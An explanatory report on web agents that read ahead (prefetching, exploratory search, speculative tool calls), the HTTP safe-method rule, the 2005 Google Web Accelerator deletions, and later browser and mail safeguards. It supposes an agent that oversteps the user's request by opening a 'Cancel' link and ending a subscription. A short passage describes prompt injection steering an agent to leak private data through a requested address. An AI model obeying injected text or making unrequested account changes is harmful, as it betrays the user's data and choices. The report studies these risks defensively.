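# Web agents that read ahead: how fetching, exploring and speculating can change things on websites, and how to limit it

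## What an agent does when it reads ahead

A web agent is a program in which a language model opens pages, clicks, types or calls tools to carry out a user's task. Some web agents read ahead, which means they open links, try out parts of a site or start tool calls before anyone knows whether the task needs them. Developers build agents this way to reduce waiting or to let the agent compare several routes before choosing one. Reading ahead is harmless only if reading changes nothing. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, makes this a rule, but each site has to follow it, and some do not.

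Suppose a user asks an agent which of her subscriptions is the cheapest to leave. Her account page has links named "Details", "Pause", "Cancel" and "Sign out". The price and renewal date are probably under "Details", but the fee for leaving early may appear only after "Cancel". The agent therefore has a reason to open a link that a careful person would avoid. "Cancel" opens a page with the fee and a confirmation button on some sites, but a link that can look identical ends the subscription at once on others.

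### What a browser sends when it opens a link

To open a link, a browser sends the site's server a request containing an address and a method, which specifies the kind of request and is GET for an ordinary link. The browser also sends cookies, small pieces of text that the site stored in the browser on an earlier visit. Once the user has signed in, one of these cookies identifies her session, and the server treats any request that carries it as hers, whether she clicked the link or an agent opened it on a guess. On her account page, the requests behind "Details" and "Cancel" may differ by a single word in the address, and HTTP does not define what that word means.

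HTTP defines a method as safe if a client using it asks only to read, as with GET. An unsafe method asks for something that may alter the server's state, as POST does when a browser submits an order form. A method is idempotent if sending the request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent but unsafe. A second request to delete a saved payment card does no further damage, but the first removes the card. POST is usually not idempotent, so a repeated order can mean two deliveries.

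"Safe" describes what the client asked for, which can differ from what the server does. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a server may still log visits or keep statistics when it answers a GET. It makes the developer of the site's application responsible for avoiding larger effects, such as triggering an order, because general server software such as Apache or Nginx cannot enforce this. If the developer of the account page made "Cancel" end the subscription on a GET, the agent's request will end it even though GET is a safe method.

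Conversely, a POST request may be harmless, since sites often use POST for searches whose conditions are too long for a URL. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) specifies a new method for such searches that is safe and idempotent like GET but can carry a body of text like POST. The specification dates from June 2026, so agents will still encounter sites that use POST for both searches and orders.

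### Three ways of reading ahead

The simplest way to read ahead is to fetch links in advance. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (Bian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called SpecCache that does this. While the main model is still reasoning about the current page, a smaller model predicts which pages the main model will request next, and the program downloads them. If the prediction is right, the page is already available when the main model requests it. This could save considerable time, because fetching and parsing a site's start page took about six seconds at the median, and waiting for the web made up as much as 53.7% of the agent's running time.

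Guessing well matters because a page can have many links. In one of the two benchmarks used to test SpecCache, the start pages had a median of 81 clickable subpages. Random guesses were right 8.9% of the time on that benchmark and 1.0% on the other, while SpecCache's guesses were right 83.3% and 54.0% of the time. SpecCache also cut the time spent waiting for the web by a factor of up to 3.2. The test used only ten questions from each benchmark.

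The hit rate measures how often the needed page was ready. It leaves out the pages that the agent opened but did not need, which are the ones that matter for the user with the subscriptions. SpecCache also finishes its speculative fetches after the main model has chosen another page, since the results may be useful later. Bian and colleagues point out that unused guesses do not interfere with the main agent's reasoning, but this does not rule out effects on the sites. Their questions concerned conferences, organisations and Wikipedia articles, where a stray fetch can hardly hurt anyone. On the account page, however, the same procedure might open "Cancel" while the main model was still reading the list.

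An agent explores to find a better plan, rather than to save time. It tries a link or button, scores the resulting page, and backtracks (returns to an earlier page state) if another path seems more promising. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, added such a search to an agent built on GPT-4o. Its success rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted copies of popular kinds of website, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks also involve images. The search takes extra time because the agent may examine up to 20 page states before each decision.

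These results are old and come from an old model. *WebOperator* (2025), a later search method, reached 54.6% on WebArena, also with GPT-4o, though it differs in more than its search. *WebOperator* also criticises earlier search methods for assuming that an agent can reverse every action. In the subscription example, an exploring agent would open "Cancel", note the fee, go back and try the next subscription. That plan is sensible if "Cancel" leads to a page that shows the fee, but if the click itself ends the subscription, the agent learns this only after the subscription has ended.

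Idempotence also matters when an agent backtracks. Koh and colleagues return to an earlier state by resetting the test site and repeating the steps that led there. An agent can't reset a live subscription service, so it would repeat those steps with the effects of its earlier requests still in place. If "Pause" works as a switch, opening it a second time would resume the subscription that the first request paused.

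An agent can also start a tool call on a guess. A tool is any function that the program around the model can run for it, such as a web search, a database query or a booking. Normally the model writes the call, stops, and waits for the result. With a speculative call, a faster model guesses the main model's next request, and the program starts the tool early. If the main model then makes the same request, the program uses the early result; otherwise it discards that result. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports predicting the next action correctly up to 55% of the time and reducing waiting by up to 20%.

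When the user's own program does the guessing, the speed-up stays below a factor of two, as Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*. This is because the method only overlaps the model's working time with the tool's. If each takes five seconds, a pair of steps takes a little over five seconds at best, instead of ten.

Discarding a result does not undo the call that produced it. Nichols and colleagues therefore restrict speculation to tools that use few resources and are stateless, so they neither depend on nor change stored state. Any other tool would need a way to roll back its calls. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) likewise excludes write actions with irreversible side effects. Both restrictions depend on knowing in advance which tools write. A tool for sending e-mail obviously does, but a tool for opening web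 pages is harder to classify, because it reads when the agent opens a "Details" link and may write when the link is "Cancel".

### Three kinds of access

How much a mistaken read can do depends heavily on how the agent reaches the site.

A text fetcher sends a GET without the user's cookies and reads the text that comes back, without running the page's scripts. *Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain fetch returned everything needed for 55.8% of the tasks in its benchmark, most of which were lookups such as a product's price or a paper's abstract. A plain fetch is little use for an account page, because without the user's cookies the server would return a sign-in form. The agent could still read the provider's public help pages about cancellation fees, which for some subscriptions might answer the question with no risk to the account. Leaving out the cookies does not prevent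 every unwanted change, however, because some links, such as many unsubscribe links in e-mails, contain a key in the address and work for whoever opens them.

A remote browser is a full browser on a machine that the agent's provider runs. It executes scripts and keeps cookies while it works, but it starts without the user's cookies, so the agent is anonymous to sites until the user signs in through it. After she signs in to a site, opening a link there can change her account, just as it could in her own browser. The agent still can't access accounts she hasn't signed in to there, such as her bank or email.

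When the agent works in the user's own browser, it has access to every account she is logged in to. This access makes the agent most useful, since it can read the account page without asking her for anything. But if it clicks "Cancel", the server treats the click as her request. Even "Sign out", the least harmful of the unwanted clicks, would interrupt the task and might leave the agent with only two of five subscriptions to compare.

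One way to try to keep speculation away from such accounts is to sort tasks in advance, as Wong and colleagues do in Skim. Skim tries a fast route built on plain fetches, but leaves any task that would change a site's state to the ordinary agent. This filter would catch an order to cancel a newspaper subscription, but it would presumably class the request in the example as reading, because the user only asked for a comparison. Even then, Skim is unlikely to fetch a "Cancel" link, because it builds addresses from patterns recorded for each site beforehand. An agent that picks freely among the links on a page doesn't have this protection, even if its task only involves reading.

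### Three ways a read can do harm

The most direct harm occurs when a server changes something in reply to a GET request. In 2005, a Google program that prefetched links deleted users' data this way. On most account pages, a request can only make such changes if it carries the session cookie, so the danger is mainly with agents in signed-in browsers.

A page's scripts can also change something on the site, even when fetching the page changed nothing. They can send requests with any HTTP method, without a click from the user or the agent. In the example, the page behind "Cancel" might be a harmless form with a script that uses up a one-time discount offer as soon as the form loads. A text fetcher avoids this because it runs no scripts. The problem does arise when a browser prerenders a page, which means loading it in a hidden tab in advance and running its scripts.

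There is little evidence on how often scripts do this. http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, a reference page, cites figures from Google's search team in which HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up under 1.5% of the requests from Google's crawlers. Scripts that run while the crawler renders a page initiate these requests, so a program that visits pages only to index them still sends some unsafe requests. But the figure is second-hand, includes two safe methods (HEAD and OPTIONS), and doesn't show whether the requests changed any site. The crawler also visits without signing in, so the figure is weak evidence about scripts on signed-in account pages.

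The address an agent requests can give away private data, even if the request changes nothing on any server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can try to get a model to request an address with something private attached to the end, such as the user's e-mail address, and then read it in the logs of the attacker's own server. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which is text on a page or in a message that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Loading an embedded image or a link preview is enough to send the data, and the user may see nothing. The attack doesn't depend on cookies, because the data comes from information the model already has about the user and her task. A bare text fetcher can therefore leak as much as a full browser if the model using it has read her account page some other way.

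Whether an agent can read ahead without such accidents depends on several questions. How far can it rely on the rule that a GET is safe, and what have browsers and mail systems done where sites broke it? Can it tell what "Cancel" will do without pressing it? When a program runs a tool on a guess, what prevents a wrong guess from making a real change? Which actions do agent browsers hold back until the user approves them, and which do they fail to catch? And how far may an agent act on an instruction it has only inferred? The user asked which subscription is the cheapest to leave, and she may well want to leave it, but she did not ask the agent to cancel anything.

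## The rule that fetching is safe, and its failure in 2005

The rule that a GET request only reads was already an established convention in 1996, according to RFC 1945, the specification of HTTP/1.0. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their specifications.) Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *12.2 Safe Methods* reproduces the passage, under which GET and HEAD, a request for a page's headers alone, "should never" mean anything more than retrieval. The passage is in the chapter on security and explains that the rule lets browsers present POST differently, so that users are aware that an action may be unsafe.

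RFC 2068, the first specification of HTTP/1.1, was published in 1997 and kept the wording "should never", as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods* shows. It moved the passage from the security chapter to the definitions of the methods, and added PUT and DELETE to POST as examples of methods that a browser might present differently.

RFC 2616, Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, changed the wording in 1999, so that GET and HEAD "SHOULD NOT" mean more than retrieval. RFC 2119 defines the capitalized term. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005), that definition lets a developer go against a SHOULD NOT for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications. Whether this loosened the rule is debatable. The earlier "should never" sounds stricter, but in lower case it had no defined force.

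The current HTTP specification, RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke's *HTTP Semantics*, 2022), describes safe methods as "essentially read-only". The same wording appeared earlier in RFC 7231, part of the 2014 revision, as quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*. According to RFC 9110, the purpose of the rule is to let crawlers and prefetching programs work "without fear of causing harm".

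Sites commonly put an action in a link's address, as in "page?do=delete". If the action is unsafe, under the current text the site's owner MUST disable it for GET and the other safe methods. Otherwise, Fielding and colleagues warn, automated programs that send a GET to every link they find will cause unfortunate side effects.

### Who answers for a side effect

All these versions acknowledge that a server may do more than retrieve a page when it answers a GET, and that no specification can prevent this. They instead specify who is responsible. The 1996, 1997 and 1999 versions say that the user did not request the side effect and therefore "cannot be held accountable" for it.

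RFC 9110 says the same of the client (the program) rather than the user. In its two examples, a server may log every request until its disk fills and it crashes, and a click on an advertisement may charge the advertiser. In both cases the client asked only for a page. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Rose (2017) read the clause as leaving this judgment to the client alone, presumably because the client cannot know what the server is doing.

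The clause assigns blame but does not prevent or repair the loss. It works well enough when the loss falls on someone who might otherwise complain about the user, such as the owner of the crashed server. In the subscription example, the loss falls on the user, who still has no subscription even though the clause puts the provider at fault.

The passage also gave the makers of client software a duty. In the versions from 1996 to 1999, it began with a reminder that the software represents the user and should let the user be aware of any action with unexpected significance. Under the narrower version in RFC 9110, a program should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions to a user. So when a program caused damage with GET requests in 2005, each side could cite part of the same section.

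### What Google Web Accelerator did

Prefetching means downloading a page before the user asks for it. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalls that it was one of the biggest research areas in web caching in the late 1990s, and that a company named CacheFlow sold a product based on it. People came to agree that prefetching was not worth the overhead for ordinary shared caches. The Mozilla browser also prefetched, but almost only links that a page's author had marked for prefetching.

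In early May 2005 Google released Google Web Accelerator, a free program for Firefox and Internet Explorer. Lukey Boy (2005) reported in *Google Web Accelerator*, a notice on the technology site Slashdot, that the program used Google's servers as a proxy and delivered pages in compressed form. It also prefetched pages. When the user opened a page, the program picked out links on it and requested the linked pages, so that the next one would be ready if she clicked. The technology writer John Gruber (2005) compared this to ordering one of everything from a take-out menu and choosing what to eat after the food arrives.

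Search engines had followed links for years without deleting people's files, because their crawlers had no accounts. A crawler that reached a private page got a sign-in form and never saw the "Delete" links behind it. The accelerator ran on the user's computer and worked from the pages the user saw, including those behind a sign-in. Haacked's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) quotes Google's privacy policy, which states that Google temporarily cached other sites' cookies used in the user's requests. A site would treat a prefetch that carried the user's session cookie as the user's own click.

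Many sites had a second precaution, a JavaScript prompt asking "Are you sure you want to delete this?" The script runs in the browser when the user clicks the link, and if the user answers no, it stops the browser from sending the request. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, without clicking, so the script never ran and the server received the same request as if the user had answered yes. A web agent that fetches addresses it has read on a page would bypass the prompt in the same way, while one that clicks links in a full browser would at least trigger it.

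The best-known damage was to Backpack, an online organiser made by the software company 37signals. On 5 May a few users reported that their pages were disappearing. The company could not explain this at first, but then found that the accelerator was prefetching the links on its pages, including links that deleted things. The next day it warned other developers in a post on its blog, Signal v. Noise, titled *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). The post includes no server logs or count of the lost pages, and it does not mention whether the company could restore the pages.

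Sites could fix the problem with a few lines of code. The accelerator added a header (a labelled line sent with a request) named X-Moz, with the value "prefetch". A site could check for this header and return status code 403, "Forbidden", before carrying out any action. 37signals did something similar for Backpack and offered code for sites built with Ruby on Rails, the programming framework developed at the company. Readers contributed versions for other systems. One of these, written in PHP, converted the header's value to capitals and then compared it with the lower-case word "prefetch", so the two never matched.

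Even a correct check works only against programs that identify themselves. A commenter named Brian argued that Backpack was still broken because the fix was purely reactive. He noted that a download tool such as wget can also use cookies and follow every link without sending the header.

### Conflicting accounts of what it fetched

37signals wrote that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page. The 225 comments under the post do not consistently support this. One reader checked his server's logs and saw prefetches only for links he had marked for prefetching. Another found that the accelerator fetched a link after he held the mouse over it for about half a second, and a third reported that it fetched ordinary links depending on both clicks and mouse movements. A reader named Matthew tried the program on his own administration pages, which had "Delete" links that worked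 by GET, and lost nothing. On its help page, Google told site owners that they did not need to change anything to benefit, but also explained how to mark the links they wanted prefetched, which left it unclear which links the accelerator would fetch.

A possible explanation appeared three days later. A reader who had insisted that the program fetched only marked links now stood "mostly corrected", but added that, according to Google's Marissa Mayer, it did not prefetch addresses containing a question mark. The question mark introduces the query string, where many sites put the action and the item it applies to. Matthew suggested that the affected sites had removed the question marks by rewriting their addresses to look tidier. This would explain why his own tests were harmless while Backpack had losses, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

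A rival explanation was that Google's servers were giving some users pages stored for others, so a stranger may have pressed "Delete" on someone else's page. This was also a guess. 37signals examined its own system, so its account is the best evidence on Backpack. The other reports of damage in the thread are anecdotes. One person wrote that his company's database had lost important sales leads, and another that he couldn't use his webmail because the accelerator kept following the "Sign out" link.

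Google soon stopped offering the download, saying it had reached its "maximum capacity of users". Some commenters suspected that the complaints were the real reason.

### The return in October 2005

By 25 October the accelerator was back, and the developers of WordPress discussed on their mailing list whether it was a danger to them. Their blogging software deleted posts in reply to GET requests. According to Google's help page for site owners, quoted in *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005), the program followed the safe-method rule of HTTP 1.1 and prefetched only links that should have no side effects. In practice, according to the same page, it skipped addresses with a query string and encrypted (https) pages.

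Another participant complained that the new version no longer identified itself in the header, so sites could not block it by returning a 403. He also doubted that Google had updated the help page recently. Bainbridge (2005), in the thread *Google Web Accelerator*, replied that worry about links such as "index.php?action=delete&id=123" was unfounded because the program would not prefetch them. Neither reported a test. If both were right, sites could no longer refuse the program and had to rely on Google to exclude such links.

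Those exclusions were imprecise. Skipping addresses with query strings stops an agent from following a link such as "account?do=cancel", but not "/subscriptions/17/cancel", which does the same thing without a question mark. It also blocks many harmless searches. Skipping encrypted pages protected most banks and shops. It evidently didn't protect Backpack, if the exclusion was already in force in May, as Google claimed in its help text at the time. Today most sites encrypt all their pages, so an agent with the same exclusion could prefetch almost nothing.

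### Whether the site or the client was at fault

Ryan Tomayko, a programmer, argued early in the comments at Signal v. Noise that a site that deletes things in response to a GET request was broken before the accelerator arrived, and that the accelerator had followed the standard. He compared such sites to those written only for Internet Explorer, which worked until someone used a different browser. He argued that programs that sit between users and sites would become more common, and that each site that misused GET made them harder to build. Mark Nottingham, who later co-edited RFC 9110, argued similarly in the same thread that caches can store copies and crawlers can look for content only because GET has no side effects.

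A year earlier, Jacobs (2004) had already advised developers to use GET for safe operations such as simple queries, and POST where a request might change something. The advice appeared in a finding for the technical architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets standards for HTML. Still, two developers in the thread admitted that they had never read the HTTP specification to find out what was proper.

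David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails and a partner at 37signals, argued that the standard left room for what the sites had done. The rule was a SHOULD NOT, so a developer with a good reason could depart from it, and many had thought a sign-in page was reason enough, because only people got past it. He said Google had sent a program into what had been a safe area, without warning. He added that browsers work hard to display badly written pages, and would have no users if they accepted only correct ones. "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows", he wrote. He had a stake in the matter, but the practice he described was common. Another commenter couldn't think of a web application he used regularly that didn't sign people out through an ordinary link.

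Mark Baker replied that the difference between SHOULD NOT and MUST NOT was immaterial. He argued that the user, with the accelerator as her agent, had not requested the deletion, so under the accountability clause the site was responsible for it under either wording. This is a good argument about blame, but it does not answer Heinemeier Hansson's complaint that Google could have foreseen the damage.

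Willison at first took Heinemeier Hansson's side. He cited the RFC 2119 definition and called putting dangerous links behind a sign-in a perfectly acceptable compromise. He changed his mind the same day, after readers described an attack that needs no accelerator. A malicious page can contain an image whose address is the "Delete" link of another site. When a user who is signed in to that site opens the page, her browser requests the image and sends her session cookie, and the site deletes her data. Requiring a sign-in had therefore never guaranteed that a person had chosen to follow the link. Willison still thought that the RFC's language covered developers who had considered the matter carefully, but that those who had overlooked such attacks had not thought hard enough.

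He then learned that POST does not prevent this attack either, because a malicious page can use a script to submit a form. A sign-in was still a poor excuse for deleting on GET, but switching to POST alone would not have made the sites secure. It would probably have stopped the accelerator from deleting things, since nobody reported that the accelerator submitted forms.

The programmer Ian Bicking defended the sites with arguments that this criticism does not refute. In his *Breaking the Web We Have*, he blames HTML for much of the misuse. An ordinary link could not send a POST, so a developer who wanted a small "Delete" next to each item in a list had to use a form with a button. HTML did not allow one form inside another, and buttons were hard to style, so links were more convenient. Many of the sites were also old and unmaintained. In the comments on his *Google at it again* (2005), Bicking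 calls it incredibly unrealistic to expect someone to repair them all because one new program had exposed a bug.

His best example is a mail site that marks messages as read. Opening a message is a request to read, so it should be a GET, but it should also leave a lasting record that the user has seen the message. If a program prefetches the whole inbox, the site marks every message as read and the user may miss an important one. A commenter at Signal v. Noise described a similar case in an office system, which locked a record when someone opened it to make changes. The first person to view the list with the accelerator running would have locked every record for everyone else.

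Neither site is clearly breaking the rule. RFC 9110 allows a GET to have side effects as long as the client has not asked for them, and marking a message as read seems to fit that description. A program that follows every link can therefore do damage even on a site whose developers tried to follow the standard. Such a program can also overload a site. Jacob Harris, another commenter, pointed out that harmless GET requests still use server time, and asked how many sites could handle twenty times their usual traffic overnight.

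The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Tomayko agreed that Google should scale the program back for the time being, and proposed that it look for common misuses of GET and avoid them. Google's exclusion of query strings was a crude version of that proposal. Bicking conceded in October that the exclusion was an improvement, though he was not sure it would be enough.

Under the current standard, the sites are now at fault, at least where an address selects an unsafe action. But a site can still violate a MUST in an RFC, and a client can't tell from a link whether the site's developer has obeyed it. Nordstrom (2009) wrote on the HTTP working group's list, four years after the dispute, that GET and HEAD should not have side effects "but often have anyway".

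There is little evidence of how much data people lost in 2005, and the accelerator probably fetched fewer links than 37signals believed. Google cited the safe-method rule as its reason for thinking that prefetching was harmless, but still kept its program from fetching links with a query string, which the rule would have allowed. However much data was lost, a client that follows every link with the user's cookies needs a similar safeguard, because the rule alone isn't enough to identify which links are safe to open.

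## How mail systems and browsers adapted, 2006 to 2026

Mail systems had a problem much like Backpack's. A company that sends newsletters can put an unsubscribe link in the List-Unsubscribe header, which mail software reads and recipients normally don't see. Anti-spam software often fetches every web address in a message's headers. Levine and Herkula (2017) explain in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* that these fetches unsubscribed people by accident, and that senders had no automatic way to tell a scanner's request from a person's. Unlike the program that followed links in Backpack, the scanners had no access to anyone's account, but they needed no session cookie because an unsubscribe link usually works for whoever opens it.

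Senders responded by making the address open a page with a confirmation button, which a person would press but a scanner would not. But the extra step led some recipients to report the mail as junk instead, which makes it harder for the sender to reach anyone's inbox. It also hindered programs with a good reason to unsubscribe someone. When a mail provider closes an abandoned mailbox, for example, nobody is there to press a button, and the provider's software would have to interpret a different confirmation page for each sender.

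Levine and Herkula's specification, RFC 8058, lets a sender's server distinguish a request to unsubscribe from a scanner's fetch. The sender adds a List-Unsubscribe-Post header with the fixed content "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". To unsubscribe someone, the mail provider sends a POST with that text as the body to the address in the List-Unsubscribe header. A scanner that only fetches the address sends a GET. The server can therefore remove the recipient when it receives the POST, and answer the GET with a page that changes nothing.

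RFC 8058 does not forbid senders from unsubscribing people on a GET request. It leaves the older uses of the unsubscribe address unchanged, so the only rule against this is HTTP's general rule on safe methods.

The specification is stricter about the POST. It fixes the body so that a malicious sender can't get a mail provider to submit an arbitrary form on somebody else's site. The request must not include cookies. The sender must sign both headers with DKIM, a system for authenticating mail, and should put a hard-to-forge key in the address. The server must not redirect the request, because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs. The mail provider must also have the user's consent, but Levine and Herkula leave open when and how it gets this, so the provider decides whether pressing "Report junk" also counts as consent to unsubscribe.

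A confirmation page stops a scanner because the scanner cannot understand the page. A web agent can read the word "Confirm" and press the button, so the page protects the user only if the agent recognises that it should stop there. A scanner can also use up a one-time sign-in link by opening it before the user does, if the site accepts the link on a GET request.

### What a browser loads in advance

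Browser makers also returned to reading ahead. Chrome once supported a hint that let developers request prerendering of another page, but the Chrome team replaced this with a method that fetched a page's resources without running its scripts. Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022) describes the return of full prerendering that year. By January 2026, Chrome and Edge supported it, Safari had it behind a flag, and Firefox did not support it.

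When a browser prefetches a page, it sends a single GET and stores only the returned HTML. When it prerenders a page, it also loads the images and other files and runs the scripts in a hidden tab, which it shows if the user clicks the link. Only prerendering therefore adds the risk from scripts to the risk from the GET.

Chrome sometimes prerenders a page without any request from the site. It may do so when the user holds the pointer over a bookmark, or while she types an address if her browsing history makes the destination likely. Chrome for Developers gives the confidence required for typed addresses as 50% in one place and 80% in another. Users can turn speculation off with the "Preload pages" setting.

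MDN's *Speculation Rules API* describes how a site's developer chooses which links on a page the browser may load early. The developer adds rules to the page or to a separate file, and each rule lists addresses or describes them by a pattern. A rule might cover every link on the site except "/logout" and addresses with "add-to-cart" in the query string. The developer can also exclude individual links by labeling them in the HTML.

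Another setting, called eagerness, controls when the browser acts on a rule. At the most cautious level, the browser waits until the user presses the mouse button or touches the link. At the next level, on a desktop computer, it waits until the pointer has rested on the link for 200 milliseconds, and at the level above that, it waits for 10 milliseconds. At the highest level, it starts at once. Chrome allows at most 50 prefetches and 10 prerenders at the highest level. At the other levels it allows two of each, and a new one replaces the oldest. These limits reduce waste, but prefetching a single sign-out link can still sign the user out.

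Developers can judge which links are safe to prefetch better than Google Web Accelerator could, because they know what their links do and the accelerator had to infer this from their addresses. But a developer can still forget to exclude a link. A rule that covers every link except "/logout" also covers "/subscriptions/17/cancel", and the browser will prefetch that address when the user's pointer rests on the link. It is safer to label the links that are known to be harmless and let the browser load only those. Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) shows how to write such rules, though most of its examples start from all links and exclude a few.

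The same guide describes a stricter arrangement at Cloudflare, a company whose servers store copies of other companies' pages and deliver them to visitors. Its Speed Brain product answers a speculative request only if it already has a copy of the page, and never passes the request on to the site's own server. The guide presents this as a way to limit the load on that server. It also prevents accidents such as cancelling a subscription, because the site's server never receives the speculative request. However, pages made for one user, such as an account page, will usually not be available in advance.

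A web agent could read a site's speculation rules too, since they are in the page or in a file named in the server's response. If a developer has excluded a link, that is only weak evidence that opening it early is a bad idea, because the developer may have excluded it just to save bandwidth. A site without speculation rules provides no such evidence.

### Limits on cookies

A prefetch within one site sends the user's cookies. When a page requests a prefetch from a different site, browsers carry it out only if the user has no cookies for that site.

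MDN gives privacy as the reason. Otherwise a site could follow a user's activity through pages that she never opened. The rule also protects accounts. A search engine's results page might include the "Cancel" link of a subscription service, but it could not make the browser prefetch that link with the user's session cookie. (An embedded image might still do so, as in the attack that changed Willison's mind in 2005.)

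Prerendering has tighter limits because it runs the page's scripts. By default, a page can prerender only pages from its own origin, meaning those with the same scheme, host and port. A page on a.example.com can prerender one on b.example.com if the second page sends a header that permits it. A page cannot prerender one on an unrelated site, and if a prerendered page tries to navigate to another site, the browser discards the prerendered page before sending the request.

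These limits don't protect the account page from its own site's rules. The user's cookies are valid there, and "Cancel" has the same origin as "Details", so the browser depends on the developer to distinguish between them.

### The Sec-Purpose header

The accelerator's X-Moz header began as a Mozilla convention, and other browser makers were slow to agree on a replacement. Peters (2010) proposed in *Output X-Purpose header for prefetch requests* that WebKit, the engine behind Safari, send "X-Purpose: prefetch" so that sites could refuse a prefetch or leave it out of their visitor statistics. Chrome used a header named Purpose. The current header is Sec-Purpose, which replaced X-Moz in Firefox 115. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* describes a plan for Chrome to stop sending its old header, and records that the makers of Firefox and Safari supported the change.

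A prefetch request carries the header value "prefetch", and a prerender request carries "prefetch;prerender". A server can refuse either by replying with an error code such as 503, and the browser then discards the attempt. 37signals used the same fix in 2005, but the header now has a standard name.

MDN and Chrome for Developers both recommend that the server send the page in advance but hold back the side effect until the user opens the page. A script on the page then triggers the effect. A news site, for example, could deliver an article early and count it against the reader's monthly allowance only when she views it. This works better than refusing the early request outright, but developers have to write code for each such effect.

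### What waits until the user opens the page

During a prerender, the browser holds back many features that a page's scripts might use. Requests for the user's location, her camera or a notification wait until she opens the page, and so do downloads. Videos don't advance, and scripts cannot open a payment window or a new browser window.

The browser also suppresses the simple dialogs that scripts use to ask questions while a prerendered page is hidden. If a script tries to open an "Are you sure?" dialog, the browser immediately returns "no", which is the safe default. Google Web Accelerator, by contrast, bypassed such prompts.

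Frames that show content from another origin also stay empty until the user opens the page. Most advertisements and other third-party components are in such frames, so MDN considers them safe to include.

While prerendering a page, the browser lets the page's own scripts send ordinary requests. It can't easily block them, because many pages consist largely of data that a script fetches after loading, and a prerender without that data would save little time. A prerender of the "Cancel" form could therefore still use up the one-time discount. The developer can prevent this by having the script check whether the page is still hidden and, if so, wait for the event that the browser fires when the user opens it. The Chrome team is working on a middle option that would prerender a page only up to its first script.

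Even if fetching a page early changes nothing on the site, the page may be out of date by the time someone looks at it. MDN describes a shop whose cart page the browser prerenders while the cart is empty. The user adds an item, opens the cart, and sees the old, empty version. Chrome keeps prefetched pages for five minutes. A server can clear them sooner by including a header in its reply to any request that changes something, such as a sign-out.

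An agent that reads ahead needs a similar rule for its own stored pages. If it has fetched the details of all five subscriptions and then pauses one at the user's request, its stored page for that subscription is out of date, and the others may be too if they share a discount. An agent that relied on these pages might recommend the wrong subscription, even if it had changed nothing by mistake.

### Addresses that are still unsafe to fetch

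MDN's guide, in a copy from August 2026, lists kinds of address that a developer should not let a browser prefetch without precautions:

- addresses that sign the user out
- addresses that switch the site's language
- addresses that add a product to the cart
- steps of a sign-in at which the server sends a one-time code by SMS
- addresses that use up an allowance, such as a monthly number of free articles, or start a timer on paid minutes
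- addresses at which the server records that an advertisement led to a sale or similar result

The first item on the list is a "Sign out" link, the same kind that kept one of the accelerator's users from reading his webmail twenty-one years earlier. Chrome for Developers says of state changes behind GET links that "sadly this is not uncommon on the web". The guides' writers see many sites and want developers to adopt speculation, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers. But neither guide gives a count, and the examples alone can't show how likely an agent is to encounter one.

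Some of these items break the rule more clearly than others. A user who clicks a link to add something to a cart is requesting a change, so the site should use POST. Opening an article that counts against an allowance is more like opening a message that the mail site then marks as read, because the reader asks only to see a page. Better use of HTTP methods would therefore remove only some of these dangers.

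The harm also depends on who is reading. A person who hovers over a link for a fifth of a second will probably click it, so an article counted early is often one she would have opened anyway. An agent that compares ten articles to recommend one may use up the whole month's allowance, even if it makes no mistake about which links are safe. The SMS code is worse in one respect, because it reaches the user when she isn't trying to sign in, and she may reasonably think someone is attacking her account.

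MDN also suggests looking for more such addresses in robots.txt, a file in which many site owners ask automated programs to stay away from certain addresses. These often lead to pages for signed-in users. Many are harmless, but some have the side effects described above. A prefetching program that avoided every address in the file would skip some useful pages and still fetch some dangerous ones, but it would have better information than the accelerator had.

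### QUERY, a read with a body

Conversely, a harmless search can look like a write. Suppose the subscription site lets the user search several years of invoices by date, product and amount, and sends these conditions in a POST request. Reschke and colleagues point out that nobody can tell that such a request only reads data unless they know the particular site. An agent therefore can't search the invoices if it avoids every POST, and may also place an order if it allows them all.

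The QUERY method, published as RFC 10008 on 15 June 2026, lets the site mark the same request as a read. The program can then repeat the request after a lost connection, and a cache can store the answer. The server can also return an ordinary address for the search, so that a program can repeat it later with a GET.

A client can find out whether a server supports QUERY by asking which methods it accepts or by trying it. A server that doesn't support the method can reply with 405, "Method Not Allowed". An agent could therefore try QUERY at little risk before considering a POST.

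Developers could misuse QUERY in the same way as GET, for example by writing a server that places an order when it receives a QUERY request. This is less likely than with GET, because developers have to choose QUERY deliberately and no old sites depend on misusing it.

Adoption of the QUERY method began before RFC 10008 was published. Gupta (2025) noted that Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had been able to parse QUERY requests since an April 2024 release. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* reports that developers had merged support into a basic HTTP library for the Rust language and were tracking it for several other systems, including Microsoft's .NET. According to the article, real adoption will probably take years.

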